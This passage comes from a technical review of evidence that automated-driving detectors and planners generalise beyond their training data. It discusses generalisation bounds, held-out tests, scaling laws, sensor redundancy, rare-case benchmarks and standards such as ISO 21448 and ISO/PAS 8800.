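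Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, avoid the network's weights altogether. They set aside a fifth of the training data, train a network on the rest and measure three things:

1. They build a simple classifier that gives each image the label most common among its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space, and count its errors on the images they set aside.
2. They count how often this classifier disagrees with the network.
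3. They count how often the network disagrees with the final network, which they train on all the data.

The final network can be wrong only if at least one of these errors or disagreements occurs, so the sum of their three rates is an upper bound on its error rate. For ResNet-50, a common image network, the rates were 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 per cent on photographs in ten categories. Allowing for sampling error raises the bound to 12.4 per cent.

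| Source | Network and task | Test error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* | Deep convolutional networks, handwritten digits | 0.8–1.0% | 8.8–9.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, 10 categories | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, 100 categories | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* | ResNet-50, 1,000 categories | 23.9% | 49.8% |
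| Göring and colleagues | Nearest-neighbour classifier with features from DINOv2, a pretrained network, 1,000 categories | 20.9% | 23.1% |

The last bound is the closest to the test error, but it is essentially the result of an ordinary test. The researchers left the pretrained network unchanged, tested the classifier on about 10,000 new images and added a margin for chance.

Ordinary testing also gives tighter bounds in the other cases. With 10,000 labelled test images and an error of 4.3 per cent, a standard calculation gives an upper bound below 4.7 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent. García-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from a separate test set. Letting the prior depend on part of the data tightens the bounds, but they note that on harder tasks this amounts to a more complicated way of splitting the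 data into training and test sets.

*Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study by outside contractors for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reaches a similar view for aviation. It tested several generalisation bounds on tasks such as finding damage on aircraft. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The study recommends adding statistical tests, simulation and error analysis, because any guarantee from a bound depends on assumptions about data quality.

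The assumption that the sample and the inputs in use come from the same distribution is a particular problem for the generalisation argument, because it means the bounds can't cover a class that is absent from the sample but present on the road. Göring and colleagues say that their method extends to distribution shift, citing a bound of 43 per cent for ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs. They calculated that bound with labelled images from ImageNet-V2 itself, so a developer would need labelled images of wheelchair users in fog to get the same assurance for them.

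### Does the network rely on the right features?

Another form of the argument is based on how the network reaches its answers. If a detector recognises people by the shape of the head and shoulders, we might expect it to recognise someone whose legs are behind a parked car, even if no such person was in the training data. If it relies on legs, we would expect it to fail.

Burton and colleagues investigated this in 2019 with SqueezeNet, the same type of small network that Gauerhof and colleagues later used for their crossing detector. They trained it on CityPersons, a collection of street images with labelled pedestrians. Each filter in such a network produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the filter responds. The researchers looked for maps that responded to the lower half of the body. They counted a map as active if its average value was higher in the lower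 part of the pedestrian's bounding box than over the whole image.

Burton and colleagues then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich and repeated the measurement. For the ten maps in their results, the rate of activation was 80 to 85 per cent without the mask and 5 to 25 per cent with it. They conclude that the network had learned features for particular body parts. They use the result as evidence against relying on miss rates alone, because a count of missed pedestrians would not show what caused each prediction.

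The experiment shows only that these ten maps respond to something in the lower half of a visible person, which is less than a safety argument needs. The researchers selected the maps because they responded to lower bodies, so a large drop after masking is unsurprising. The paper doesn't report how many masked pedestrians the detector missed. In its one illustration, the detector still finds a woman whose lower body is masked. Other maps may have been enough to detect her, so the result can't establish that the network depends too much on legs.

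Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors miss people more often when their legs are hidden, which is more direct evidence that detectors rely on lower bodies. But they needed images of such people to measure this.

Changing the features inside a network is another way to test whether they matter. Göring and colleagues trained networks to read house numbers while penalising them for giving similar feature vectors to images of the same digit. The networks still classified nearly all the training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images fell towards chance. This is good evidence that grouping similar images together helps a network generalise, although the penalty may also have damaged other useful features. The experiment doesn't show which groups a pedestrian detector forms, or whether a person in a wheelchair would fall into the right one.

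Evidence about features is most useful for deciding what to test next. If a detector seems to rely on legs, the team should test it on people whose legs are hidden by parked cars or long coats. Burton warns that methods for looking inside a network may not measure properties that lead to errors, but considers them useful alongside other evidence.

### Does generalisation remove the need for coverage?

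Developers can check whether a model generalises to a class only by testing it on examples of that class. If the training data lacks wheelchair users in fog, the test data must contain them. The coverage requirement therefore moves from the training data to the test data, which may need more examples. In the earlier example of children running out from behind parked vehicles, Waymo's fleet would need about 18 years at its late-2025 mileage to record 3,000 independent cases. Collecting the 7,600 cases needed for a joint claim about 100 classes would take about 46 years.

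The coverage argument also has to show that training on the dataset produced acceptable behaviour in every class. Both arguments therefore need the same test results, and the coverage argument differs only in requiring developers to show that each class was in the training data. Even Burton's later work does not separate the two arguments. The 2022 paper, which analyses a pedestrian detector, lists a balanced training set as the design measure against a lack of generalisation, with coverage of the ODD as the metric.

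Defenders of the generalisation argument can reply that testing often takes fewer examples than training, which is true when the permitted miss rate is fairly high. For a limit of 10 per cent, 29 varied encounters without a miss are enough, and a network would probably need many more to learn an unfamiliar class. Developers with only 40 recordings of children running out may gain more by testing on them than by training on them. But at a limit of 0.1 per cent the advantage disappears, because the test needs 3,000 independent examples, which would also make a useful training set.

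Developers can also use assumptions about structure to apply results from some classes to others. The crossing example has 216 classes, and measuring each one separately takes 216 sets of test cases. Suppose instead that each condition changes the odds of a miss by a fixed factor, whatever the other conditions are:

ln(m / (1 − m)) = base + type of person + view + occlusion + weather + sunlight

Here m is the miss rate. This model has only 11 unknown numbers, one for the base and ten for the differences between levels. If the detector misses 2 per cent of adults in dry weather, the odds of a miss are 1 to 49. If being a child multiplies the odds by 8 and fog multiplies them by 3, the odds for a child in fog are 24 to 49, which is a miss rate of about 33 per cent. The developers can predict this rate without testing the detector on children in fog.

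The prediction holds only if the assumption does, and several results give reason to doubt the assumption. In the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, for example, the gap between women and men depended on the time of day. The crossing detector did worse on fully visible pedestrians 400 to 600 pixels tall than on those half that size, although one would expect larger figures to be easier to find. Developers should therefore test the model's predictions on some of the hardest combinations, which still takes far fewer cases than testing all 216 classes.

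Fränzle, in *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, proposes combining statistical guarantees about a learned component with the system's architecture and with constraints on how things can move. For example, a pedestrian cannot vanish from the road between two frames, so tracking software can fill in a missed detection. If each frame had a 20 per cent chance of a miss and the frames were independent, the detector would miss five in a row only 0.03 per cent of the time. Real misses tend to come in runs, however, because the fog or odd pose that caused the first miss is still there in the next frame. Burton also distinguishes scattered errors, which later processing can filter out, from consecutive ones, which are harder to detect.

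### Monitors and redundant sensors

The detector does not have to control all of the risk alone. Burton adds run-time measures to the argument and requires each measure to catch a minimum share of a given type of error. This share is called the measure's diagnostic coverage. If a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those misses, 0.1 per cent of pedestrians still go undetected.

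With such a monitor, the detector needs to meet a limit of only 1 per cent, which takes 299 cases without a miss instead of 2,995. But the developers must also test the monitor. To show a diagnostic coverage of at least 90 per cent, they need 29 independent misses, and the monitor must catch them all. A detector that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians produces 29 misses in about 2,900 encounters, which is nearly as many as the 2,995 cases needed without the monitor. The developers could collect misses faster by selecting difficult scenes, but they would then have to argue that the monitor also catches misses in ordinary scenes.

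Redundant sensors can offer a larger saving. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper warns against an "approval trap", in which a company that builds the vehicle first and then tries to prove its safety by test driving alone would need a large fleet and many years.

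Their simplified example has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. The estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, which allow for the chance that a sensor without any recorded misses will fail in future. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail is

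p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000. Testing the combined system as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

This saving depends heavily on independence. If heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000, the system fails at about ten times the calculated rate, and a sample of 1,000 encounters will probably contain no such case. To show from test data alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the joint failure rate is below 0.000011 per encounter, developers would need about 270,000 encounters without a joint failure. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, because the sensors work in different ways, and their framework analyses dependent performance separately. Engineers can support the assumption with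 physical reasons and targeted tests in spray, fog and low sun, but they again need a list of conditions to choose those tests.

A monitor can also detect unfamiliar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution detection. This seems well suited to classes missing from the training data, because the car could slow down when it encounters one. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) identifies several weak points in this argument: developers may be unable to define which inputs count as unfamiliar, they have few real examples for testing, and they may not know how many of the detector's errors involve unfamiliar inputs. How the system responds to an alarm also matters, since SMIRK's safety cage often made the system ignore the construction worker.

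### Confidence in the argument

Every version of the generalisation argument contains an inductive step from what developers measured to what will happen on the road. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and says the aim is to make it as small as possible. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates as an assurance gap. The gap is hard to close because nobody knows exactly how often each triggering condition occurs.

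The paper sorts the uncertainty into four levels, using a hierarchy published by Dow in 2012. Applied to a test of the crossing detector, they are roughly as follows:

| Level | Source of uncertainty | Question for the crossing detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world | How much do results vary from one encounter to the next? |
| 2 | Limited statistical evidence | How wide is the confidence interval around the miss rate? |
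| 3 | Incomplete or invalid evidence | Do the test encounters represent British crossings? |
| 4 | Missing knowledge of how things work | Do we know what counts as a pedestrian, and what makes the detector fail? |

The 3/n rule deals with the first two levels. Increasing the sample from 3,000 to 30,000 cases makes the bound ten times tighter, but it does not help if all the recordings come from one sunny town. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* warns that the formal conditions for such results, including independent samples and an unchanged distribution, often do not hold in practice. A team that is only 80 per cent sure its sample is representative should not claim 95 per cent confidence in the result.

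Some researchers try to combine all these doubts into a single confidence score for the whole assurance case. The paper advises caution because the scores depend on subjective judgements about each part. It favours written confidence arguments, which Burton and colleagues proposed for their claim points in 2019. In these arguments, developers identify what could undermine each claim and explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. For the claim that the test data is sufficient, they could explain where they recorded the encounters, how they kept them separate from the training data and which conditions they could not find.

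If too much doubt remains, developers can change what the detector must do. In its analysis of a pedestrian detector, the paper notes that an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian could lead to severe uncertainty. It suggests, among other options, requiring the car to detect all obstacles, human or not. The car would then have to detect a person in a carnival costume as an obstacle, even if the network could not identify them as a person. The car may also brake for a drifting plastic bag, so developers would have to show that false alarms are rare enough not to cause crashes.

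## How well do driving models generalise beyond their training data?

Researchers can test generalisation by leaving a city, weather condition or type of object out of the training data and then testing the model on it. End-to-end models have planned much worse in cities missing from their training data, but one model handled two situations left out of its training data that combined familiar elements. There is less evidence on new types of object because the test sets contain few of them.

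### Changed conditions and new objects

Engineers often call a rare and difficult situation a corner case. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define the term by what the training data contains. Let P be the distribution of the training data, x an image and y its label. The image is a corner case if P(x, y) is close to zero, which can happen in two ways:

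- In a co-variate corner case, the whole image looks unfamiliar but shows familiar things, so P(x) ≈ 0 and P(y) > 0. An example is a pedestrian in fog when all the training images show clear weather.
- In a semantic corner case, the image as a whole looks familiar but part of it shows a new kind of object, so P(y) ≈ 0. An example is a bear on an ordinary street.

Defining corner cases as situations missing from the training data can give quite different results from listing difficult situations. Schmidt and colleagues note that an earlier scheme classifies a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler drive only in traffic jams. A child stepping out from behind a parked car is no longer a corner case once the training data includes such scenes, but the situation stays dangerous because the car has so little time to react. Developers therefore can't replace their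 list of critical situation classes with a search for unfamiliar images.

The definition also describes the data, not what the network has learned from it. Foggy images stop being corner cases once developers add fog to the training data, even if the network still performs badly in fog.

### New places

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the end-to-end model SparseDrive only on the Boston recordings in nuScenes, then tested it in three districts of Singapore. The paper also tried test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself while in use.

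| Place | Path error | Path error, adapted | Collision rate | Collision rate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The path error was 74 to 116 per cent higher in Singapore than in Boston, and the collision rate was higher by at least as large a percentage. This is probably partly because traffic in Singapore drives on the left. The Singapore districts of One-North and Queenstown have nearly the same path error but very different collision rates, so a single figure for Singapore would be misleading.

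These results are open-loop, meaning researchers compared the planned path with a recording in which nobody reacts to the plan. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so its mistakes affect the situations it has to handle next.

Adaptation recovered 10 to 36 per cent of the lost path accuracy. It also creates a problem for the assurance case, because the model driving the vehicle is no longer exactly the one the verification team tested.

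Some of the gap may exist because the Singapore scenes are harder for any model. *CityGen* (2026) proposes a benchmark that can help separate this effect from that of the training data. It compares a model trained on both cities with one trained only on Singapore, using the same Boston scenes to test both. Any difference in their results must therefore come from the training data, although the model trained on both cities also has more of it.

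The standard nuScenes split uses scenes from Boston and Singapore for both training and testing, so it doesn't measure how well a model generalises to a new city. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) argues that geographic overlap between training and test data inflates the scores of end-to-end models.

Driving decisions seem to transfer less well than recognition. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text, on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on 100,000 from each of four other regions, including Europe and the United States. The model's scene descriptions remained consistently good, but its motion planning deteriorated more than any other ability, especially its choice of manoeuvre. The paper attributes this to local traffic conventions. A pedestrian detector may therefore need less local data than an end-to-end model, whose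 training examples must also show how to drive.

However, a model may not need recordings of local drivers to improve in a new city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), planners trained on data from Singapore were trained further on maps of Boston and Pittsburgh, using a reward function. They performed substantially better in those cities than planners without the further training.

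### New weather and light

Night is one of the simplest conditions to leave out of training data. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a detector trained on daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, performed much worse at night.

Schmidt and colleagues measured how fog affects two networks, P2F and U3HS, which assign a class to every pixel. The training images came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather, and they added synthetic fog at three densities to the test images. They also tested a monitor that fits a probability distribution to the feature vectors of the training images and flags any image that is improbable under it.

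| Fog density | Overlap with correct areas, P2F | Overlap with correct areas, U3HS | Monitor's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 75.8% | 58.8% | 67.8% |
| 0.01 | 73.6% | 56.2% | 87.2% |
| 0.02 | 68.5% | 51.9% | 98.5% |

AUROC is the chance that the monitor ranks a random foggy image as more unusual than a random clear one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The monitor often missed light fog, which did little harm, but was very good at detecting the fog that did the most harm. This is encouraging for a car that should slow down or stop in unfamiliar weather, although tests on three densities of artificial fog are limited evidence.

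The monitor scored above 99 per cent on most of the other datasets, including recordings from India and ACDC, which contains real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. But it also scored 99.9 per cent on A2D2, another dataset of German roads, which Schmidt and colleagues chose as an example of a minor change. The monitor probably reacted to differences such as the camera as well as to the conditions on the road. It detects that an image is different, but developers still have to find out whether the difference is dangerous.

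The networks' own uncertainty was a much worse guide. When the researchers averaged U3HS's uncertainty over all the pixels in an image, the AUROC for Indian roads was only 9.5 per cent, which means the network was usually more confident on Indian streets than on the familiar ones. A car that slowed down only when this average was high would tend to slow down on the familiar streets rather than the Indian ones.

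### New kinds of object

To hold out an object class properly, researchers have to remove every training scene that contains it. If they deleted only the labels, the objects would stay in the scenes and the network could learn to treat them as background. *ALOOD* (2026), a method for finding unknown objects in lidar data, follows this rule on nuScenes.

For camera images, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two test sets of road obstacles outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. A filtered version of Lost and Found has 1,709 obstacles from seven categories, recorded in surroundings similar to Cityscapes. The SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle set has 31 different obstacles and includes scenes at night and in snow.

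These are small numbers of object types. Even if a system found all 31 obstacles every time, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of object types it misses would be about 9 per cent. This limit holds only if the 31 are a random sample of everything that might lie on a road, which is hardly possible.

The systems in these tests only have to recognise that something is unknown, not name it. That could be enough for safety if the car avoids every obstacle in its path. Schmidt and colleagues tested their two networks, U3HS and P2F, on Lost and Found, with and without synthetic fog. Without fog, U3HS reached an average precision (AP) of 55.8 and P2F 66.6. At a setting that finds 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels, U3HS wrongly flagged 26.1 per cent of the other pixels and P2F 16.8 per cent, so a car that braked for every false alarm would hardly move.

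Fog made the unknown objects harder for U3HS to find. In the densest fog, its AP fell to 50.1 and its false alarm rate rose to 40.8 per cent. But P2F's AP rose slightly to 69.6, and its false alarm rate was almost unchanged at 17.6 per cent. Developers therefore can't predict the combined effect of a new object and new weather from the effect of each alone, and a result for one network may not hold for another.

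### New combinations of familiar elements

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted examples of recorded human driving into 23 types of scenario. They held two types out of training, moving around an obstacle on a highway and waiting in traffic to turn. They trained models on 50,000, 700,000 and 2 million examples of the other 21 types.

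With 50,000 examples, the model's path error was clearly larger on the held-out types than on similar types from the training data. The gap narrowed quickly as the data grew. The largest model even did better on the highway obstacles than on some types it had trained on. Zheng and colleagues explain that the training data contained both fast driving and slow driving around obstacles, and the model learned to combine them.

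This is some of the best evidence for the generalisation argument, because the researchers strictly filtered the test scenes to avoid overlap with the training types. But they held out only two types, both made of familiar parts, and measured the error in open loop. A scene where a child runs out from behind a van may also be made of familiar parts, but a small path error in other scenes is weak evidence that the car would stop in time.

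More data does not always give a model this ability. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) studied simple images of single objects and found that more examples of the same combinations did not help networks to recognise new ones, but more variety did. The paper also proves that two combinations for each value are enough if the network's features have a linear structure, meaning that an image's vector is the sum of separate vectors for its elements. In the crossing example, this could let developers leave out four of the 12 pairs of weather and type of person.

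The proof depends on that structure, so developers would have to test whether their own detector has it.

### Do rare cases improve as fast as the average?

Three large studies of scaling laws, which describe how error falls as data or computing power grows, give reasons to doubt that more data improves every class at the same rate. Developers therefore may not be able to track only the average error and wait for more data to improve every class.

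Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They kept the training and test areas apart. For most manoeuvres, the following curve fitted the results best:

error = ε + βxᶜ

Here x is the number of hours, c is negative, and ε is the error that would remain with unlimited data. A slightly different curve fit the data for turns better. The table gives the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds. The last column is calculated from the fitted curves.

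| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error at 4,096 hours | Error at 8,192 hours | Fall in error from 16 to 8,192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m | 42% |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m | 41% |
| Lane change | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m | 30% |

Turns improved about as much as lane keeping despite being much rarer, while lane changes improved less, so rarity alone does not determine how fast a class improves. Changes in the less common manoeuvres can also go unnoticed in the average error. Adding side cameras left the overall error about the same but reduced the error for turns and lane changes by 4 to 5 per cent.

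Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing the overall error by another 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours of data, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. Even these figures may be too low, because their method tended to underestimate the data needed. Using a larger network helped much more, matching the smaller network's best result with about 3,000 hours of data.

Zheng and colleagues found that doubling the data lowered the average path error by about 12 per cent. They also added examples of two types of situation that the model handled poorly, both involving side roads, while keeping the total at 2 million. Raising the first type from 4,972 to 21,836 examples cut its error by a third, and raising the second from 643 to 2,569 cut its error by about a quarter. At the average rate of improvement, cutting the first type's error by a third would take roughly eight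 times as much data of every kind. Targeted collection is therefore the better choice when developers know which types are weak.

The largest of the three studies is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It used 447,000 hours of driving to train models that predict how road users will move. The loss fell steadily as computing power grew, at different rates for Waymo's cars, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The curve also began to level off, and Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether this was because traffic is partly unpredictable or because their data and inputs were limited. The models received the positions of road users rather than camera images, so the study does not test whether a detector would find an unusual pedestrian.

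Results for closed-loop driving differ between studies. At Waymo, failures in simulation fell as computing power grew, but these failures included both collisions and progress much faster or slower than a human driver's. In NVIDIA's simulator, the distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at about 1 kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Zheng and colleagues' safety score rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The NVIDIA test covered only two highway scenarios with little traffic, so the plateau may not apply elsewhere. Even so, a falling path error may not make the car safer.

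Even lane changes are common compared with a child running out from behind a van. A curve for a manoeuvre that makes up 3 per cent of the data is a poor basis for predicting performance on a class that makes up 0.001 per cent.

### Benchmarks of rare situations

A benchmark of rare situations measures performance that an average over ordinary driving hides, but its value depends on what its creators count as rare. Xu and colleagues mined Waymo's end-to-end dataset from the company's recordings, selecting situations that together make up about 0.03 per cent of the miles driven. Individual classes, such as a cyclist losing control, are much rarer. The dataset has 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds in 11 categories, and its test set includes some cities that do not appear in training.

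*nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of 20,000 clips, defines rarity by difficulty. An automatic rater scored each clip, and human experts checked those that scored at least 5 and accepted 81.72 per cent of them. A score of 5 or 6 means that the car must clearly adjust its behaviour, for example by yielding, but there is no immediate near-conflict. These clips make up 81.3 per cent of the dataset, while only 0.4 per cent, or about 80 clips, score 9 or 10. Roadworks account for a large share of the clips, so a model could do well on this benchmark mainly because it handles roadworks.

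Waymo's benchmark also scores models using human judgement. Raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model receives the score of the highest-rated path that its own path follows closely. At higher speeds, this means being within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of that path after three seconds. The model's score drops quickly outside these limits but never below 4. This is fairer than measuring the distance to one recorded path, because a driver can often either brake or steer around an obstacle.

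| Model | Approach | Driving data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | – | 7.543 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language model | Waymo's set, nuPlan, nuScenes | 7.556 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model | Waymo's set and three others | 7.717 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language model | Waymo's set only | 7.736 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model | Waymo's set, nuPlan | 7.779 |
| Poutine | Vision-language model | Waymo's set, CoVLA | 7.986 |

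A path needed at least 6 points from raters to count as safe and feasible. All these averages meet that threshold, but a model could average 8 and still choose unsafe paths in a third of the scenes, if it scored the minimum of 4 there and 10 in the rest. A safety argument would therefore need the share of unsafe paths in each of the 11 categories.

The choice of test scenes can greatly affect a planner's collision rate, as *RoCA* (2025) shows. On the full nuScenes validation set, the rate was 0.28 per cent for AD-MLP, which relies on the car's own recent motion and uses no camera images, and 0.39 per cent for VAD-T, which does use cameras. On a targeted part of the same set, AD-MLP's rate rose to 1.40 per cent while VAD-T's stayed at 0.39 per cent. Most ordinary driving is so predictable that a planner can seem safe without using camera images.

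### What do pretrained models add?

Poutine, AutoVLA and HMVLM all build on Qwen2.5, a general model that learned from other data before it was trained to drive. That data may include examples of wheelchairs, carnival costumes and fallen trees that a driving dataset lacks. Outside knowledge can bring large gains. For example, using the general detector OWL more than doubled FOMO-3D's average precision on rare classes.

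The results on Waymo's benchmark are mixed. A vision-language model came first, but UniPlan beat the other two vision-language models, and the small Swin-Trajectory scored almost as high as AutoVLA. Xu and colleagues suggest that models which reason in words benefit more from extra driving datasets. The scores in the table hardly support this, because AutoVLA used three datasets and scored lower than HMVLM, which used one. The models also differ in their reasoning examples and final training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

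*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) used a vision-language model to help train a driving model in one simulated town, then tested it in four others. All the methods tested did poorly in the unfamiliar towns. The model completed 5.8 per cent of its tasks on average, compared with 14.3 per cent for the best competing method. Its collisions happened at an average of 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for both competitors. This may reflect a better sense of risk, but it could also be because the model drives more slowly in general.

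As with OWL, developers may be unable to count what a general model learned from, which makes coverage harder to argue even where performance improves. Very large datasets can also have gaps. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports that LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned web images, rarely or never shows many plausible combinations of objects and attributes. For example, it may contain many images of wheelchairs and many of fog, but very few of wheelchairs in fog.

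Pretraining also makes held-out tests harder to interpret. If developers remove all wheelchair users from the driving data and the detector still finds them, it may have generalised, or it may have learned about wheelchairs during pretraining. The detection is useful in the car either way, but it is weak evidence that the detector would find a class missing from both the driving data and the pretraining data. Developers who use a pretrained model can still count coverage in their own data, but they should base any claim about classes missing from that data on separate tests of each class.

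### What does driving in a new city prove?

When a company launches driverless cars in a new city, it can measure their performance in real traffic, including situations that no benchmark contains. Good results are evidence of generalisation only if the company did not first record the city's streets and retrain the model on them. If it did, the training data included the city, and the results support the coverage argument instead. To show generalisation, the company would then have to publish how the model performed there before the retraining.

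Local recordings can be useful even when they show other road users' driving. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of such driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. However, Waymo's cars recorded all the data, so recordings from other sources may be less useful.

Developers often compare their vehicles' crash rates with those of human drivers. The comparison is fair only if both groups drive on similar roads at similar times and the same kinds of crash count for both. Even then, a fleet can have a lower crash rate overall but a higher one in a particular class of situation. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, two of which involve people crossing an unlit road. An automated fleet that has 20 such crashes and 30 others over the same distance has half as many crashes in total, but ten times as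 many involving people crossing an unlit road.

A fleet will also encounter few examples of the rarest classes in a new city. At the earlier rate of one child running into the road per million kilometres, it will encounter about ten in 10 million kilometres. Even if it avoids all ten, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate for this class is about 26 per cent.

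## What do standards and regulators accept as an argument about data?

As of December 2026, the detailed requirements for training data are in voluntary standards, while binding rules for automated vehicles mostly concern how safely the vehicle drives. None of the documents below sets a minimum number of images or a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. The documents don't present coverage and generalisation as alternatives the way the 2019 paper does, so the last column is an interpretation.

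| Document | Binding? | Duty about training data | Number | Generalisation evidence in place of coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | No | General guidance | Developer sets it | Largely yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | No | Requirements for each dataset, based on nine properties | Developer sets it | No, both needed |
| UL 4600 | No | An argument that the data is adequate | Developer sets it | Only if the argument also deals with the gaps |
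| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | No | Little of its own | Developer sets it | Largely yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, but not directly for type-approved vehicles | Relevant, representative and complete data | None | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | None comparable to Article 10 | Indicative fatality rate | Largely yes |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Coverage duties concern tests | Manufacturer sets targets | Largely yes |
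| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes | None | None | Largely yes |
| US federal rules | No specific rule for automated driving | None | None | No argument required |

A voluntary standard can still matter in law. A carmaker may require its suppliers to follow one, and a court may use it as a measure of good practice.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. If developers know that their detector misses children behind parked vans, that scenario is known and hazardous. A carnival costume that nobody has thought of may be unknown and hazardous. Once testers come across it, it becomes known, and developers can retrain the detector or restrict the ODD.

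The standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk in both hazardous areas is acceptable. They choose the acceptance criterion themselves and derive a validation target from it, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Training data is one way to reduce the risk, so good test results can largely make up for a class missing from the data.

Werling and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 as vague about how to derive a component's performance requirement from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. They also find ISO 26262, the older standard for hardware and software faults, a poor fit for perception because it calls for engineers to resolve every error they find. No current detector will locate every pedestrian to within a metre under every combination of conditions, however long engineers work on it.

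### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset as a product with its own lifecycle. Developers write requirements for the dataset, design it, collect and label the data, check the result and maintain it. They also carry out a dataset safety analysis to find possible faults in the data and work out how each could lead to a dangerous output. For example, annotators who see only small versions of the images may overlook people behind parked cars, and the network may then learn to treat such people as background. To prevent this, the developers could require full-size images and a second annotator.

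Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list the nine data properties in the specification: accuracy, completeness, correctness or fidelity, independence of datasets, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Temporality matters because data collected in 2015 would contain hardly any electric scooters. The specification requires developers to cover the operational domain but does not define the boundary between "light rain" and "heavy rain", so developers have to take such boundaries from other standards or expert judgement.

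As Hawkins summarises the specification, each safety requirement on the AI system must also trace back to a requirement from outside the system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of functional insufficiency. In his stop-sign example, the requirement starts with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. If that number were 0.01 and the car passed 100 stop signs in that distance, it could miss one sign in 10,000. Engineers then work out how many video frames the detector may get wrong for each sign.

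The developers supply every number in this chain. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the vehicle's risk target into requirements for the AI component. They say this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems and above.

Developers do not have to fill every gap in the data. If the AI system meets its requirements for only part of its input space, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the larger system. For a detector trained without fog data, those engineers could exclude fog from the ODD.

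ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of document that ISO reviews after three years and must convert or withdraw after six. It was published in December 2024, so its first review is due in 2027.

### Representative data and deliberate over-sampling

ISO/PAS 8800 defines representativeness as a distribution that "corresponds to the information in the environment of the phenomenon to be captured" and is free of biases. Read literally, this definition conflicts with over-sampling, which deliberately changes how common each class is.

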